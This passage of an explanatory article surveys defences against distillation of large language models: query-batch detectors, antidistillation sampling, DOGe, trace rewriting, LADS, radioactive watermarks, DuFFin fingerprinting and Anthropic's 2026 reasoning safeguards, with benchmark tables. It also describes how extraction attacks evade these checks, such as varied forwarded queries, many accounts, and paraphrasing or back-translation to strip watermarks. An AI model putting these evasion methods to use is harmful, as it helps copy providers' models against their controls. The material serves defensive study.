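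Here $k$ is the similarity of two queries, and each bar denotes an average over pairs. If the batch resembles ordinary traffic, its queries are as similar to that traffic as they are to one another, and the result is close to zero. A batch of near-identical queries makes the first term large. SEAT instead counts the pairs of queries that are unusually similar, and PRADA, designed for image classifiers, checks the distances between queries.

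| Detector | Plain imitation, batches caught | QEDKS, batches caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

QEDKS was easy to detect because its thousand queries all derived from three questions. The queries for plain imitation were mostly real people's instructions, which made them hard to detect from their text. A lab that forwards its customers' questions would be hard to detect for the same reason. The false-alarm rates are very rough, since Liu and colleagues measured them on only four batches of ordinary queries.

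### Answers that teach less

A provider can also change its answers so that a model learns less from them. Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025. Diao and colleagues describe it as steering the victim towards tokens that would make a student worse at the task. As in prediction poisoning, the provider works with a stand-in for the student. It computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which changing the stand-in's weights $\theta$ most increases its errors. For each possible next token $y$, it then estimates

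$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\log P_{\theta + \varepsilon g}(y) - \log P_{\theta}(y)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\Delta(y)$ is positive, the token becomes more likely as the stand-in gets worse, and training on that token should therefore push a student in the harmful direction. The victim picks its next token with probability proportional to

$$P_V(y)^{1/\tau} \, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)},$$

where $\tau$ is the usual temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the victim finds two words equally likely, and $\Delta$ is 5 for the first and 0 for the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the first word's probability rises from 50% to 62%. A stronger setting would mislead the student more, but would also make the victim choose words it considers worse.

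Another defence, DOGe, retrains the last layer of the victim model so that its answers stay useful to people but are harder for a student model to learn from. Trace rewriting instead uses a language model to rewrite each complete answer before the customer receives it.

Liu and colleagues tested all three defences on a Qwen victim with 72 billion parameters and a substitute with 7 billion. These are the substitute's accuracies, again with 1,000 queries:

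| Attack | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of the QEDKS substitute by 3.5 points. No other combination of defence and attack lowered accuracy by more than 1.1 points, and two raised it slightly. Trace rewriting was the only defence that lowered accuracy in all three attacks, but by less than a point each time.

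The weak results may partly reflect how little the substitutes had learned. Even with unaltered answers, plain imitation gave a similarity of about zero, so there was hardly any imitation to prevent. Plain imitation used one pass over the data, while QEDKS used two passes and a learning rate ten times as high. A defence might matter more against a lab that trains on millions of answers.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for customers suspected of distillation. This spares most users, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also say that the companies they accuse check the quality of answers to detect such measures.

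### Giving different accounts the same luck

Diao and colleagues designed lossless anti-distillation sampling, or LADS, to avoid harming honest users. LADS leaves the model and its probabilities unchanged and controls only the random numbers that the model uses to choose among likely words. The provider groups questions by meaning and counts how often each account has asked questions from each group. It then computes the random numbers from the group, the count and a secret key.

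Suppose a problem has two equally likely solutions and 50 accounts each ask for one. Ordinary sampling would return about 25 copies of each solution. With LADS, all 50 accounts get the same one, so an attacker who combines their answers collects duplicates. If they all ask again, LADS makes a new random choice, again shared by every account. Each account still sees independent answers with the model's usual probabilities, so a customer with only one account can't notice any difference.

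In the simplest version, which ignores the content of the questions, $K$ accounts with $T$ queries each yield only $T$ different answers. A standard bound on the gap between a model's errors on its training data and on new data then changes from

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}\right) \quad\text{to}\quad O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

The bound becomes ten times as large for an attacker with 100 accounts. The attacker can compensate by sending more queries from each account, but heavy use of one account is easier to detect.

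Diao and colleagues tested LADS with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The students did worse at mathematics and programming than those trained on ordinary samples. LADS should work best when an attacker asks many similar questions to copy one skill. It has less effect when an attacker asks about different things across accounts, because questions in different groups get unrelated random numbers. The customers' questions that Moonshot allegedly forwarded would probably be this varied.

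### Marks that a copy should inherit

Providers can instead watermark their answers, so that a model trained on them shows evidence of their source. One method uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary for each position, and makes those tokens more likely. In MEA-Bench, the method adds 2 to their logits, which would raise their share from 25% to 71% if all tokens had been equally likely. A student trained on the text may become slightly more likely to produce the same tokens, and the owner can test for this statistically. Sander and colleagues call such watermarks "radioactive", and detected their traces in students even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked.

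GINSEW hides a signal in the word probabilities that rises and falls like a wave, and antidistillation fingerprinting adds a pattern chosen to survive training. Neither produced dependable evidence in MEA-Bench. The results for the radioactive watermark were worse than a simple failure to detect copies. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if the student had no preference for the favoured tokens, so a small number counts as evidence of copying:

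| Attack | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The QEDKS student's result would normally be overwhelming evidence of a watermark, but it was almost identical when there was no watermark. An owner who relied on it in a dispute would have been wrong about the watermark. For the SODA student, the apparent evidence of a watermark was stronger without one than with one.

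The wrong answers that Krishna and colleagues planted as a watermark survived best when the substitute model trained for more passes over the data. The light training in MEA-Bench may therefore have weakened the watermarks as well as the substitutes.

An attacker can also rewrite watermarked answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried a paraphrasing model and translation into French and back. For the radioactive watermark, paraphrasing raised the p-value from 0.309 to 0.528 and translation raised it to 0.797, but the original value was already too high to prove anything. Rewriting also made the substitute model worse, with translation lowering its accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6% and its similarity to the victim from 0.377 to 0.088.

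The tenth defence, DuFFin, needs no mark. It measures how often a suspect model gives the same answer as the victim on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three copies matched the victim on 25% to 47% of questions, while four models that had not been trained on the victim's answers matched it on 28% to 71%. The 71% came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the same developer as the victim. A shared origin or similar ability can easily look like copying in such a test.

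### Anthropic's new safeguards

In October 2026, Anthropic reported better results from safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, a drop of about 90% to 99%, based on early evidence. However, researchers and attackers have sometimes recovered reasoning that a provider meant to hide.

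The figure covers only reasoning, which is part of what a competitor could learn from Claude. Final answers, working code and grades are useful training data too, and Anthropic's February post lists coding and grading among the labs' targets. Anthropic also has to base its estimate of the amount harvested on the activity it can identify, so if some distillers switched to undetected accounts, the measured drop would be larger than the real one.

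The defences can block legitimate requests from ordinary customers. The classifiers that block suspicious requests have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifiers could block up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones. Customers may also have to pay for blocked requests.
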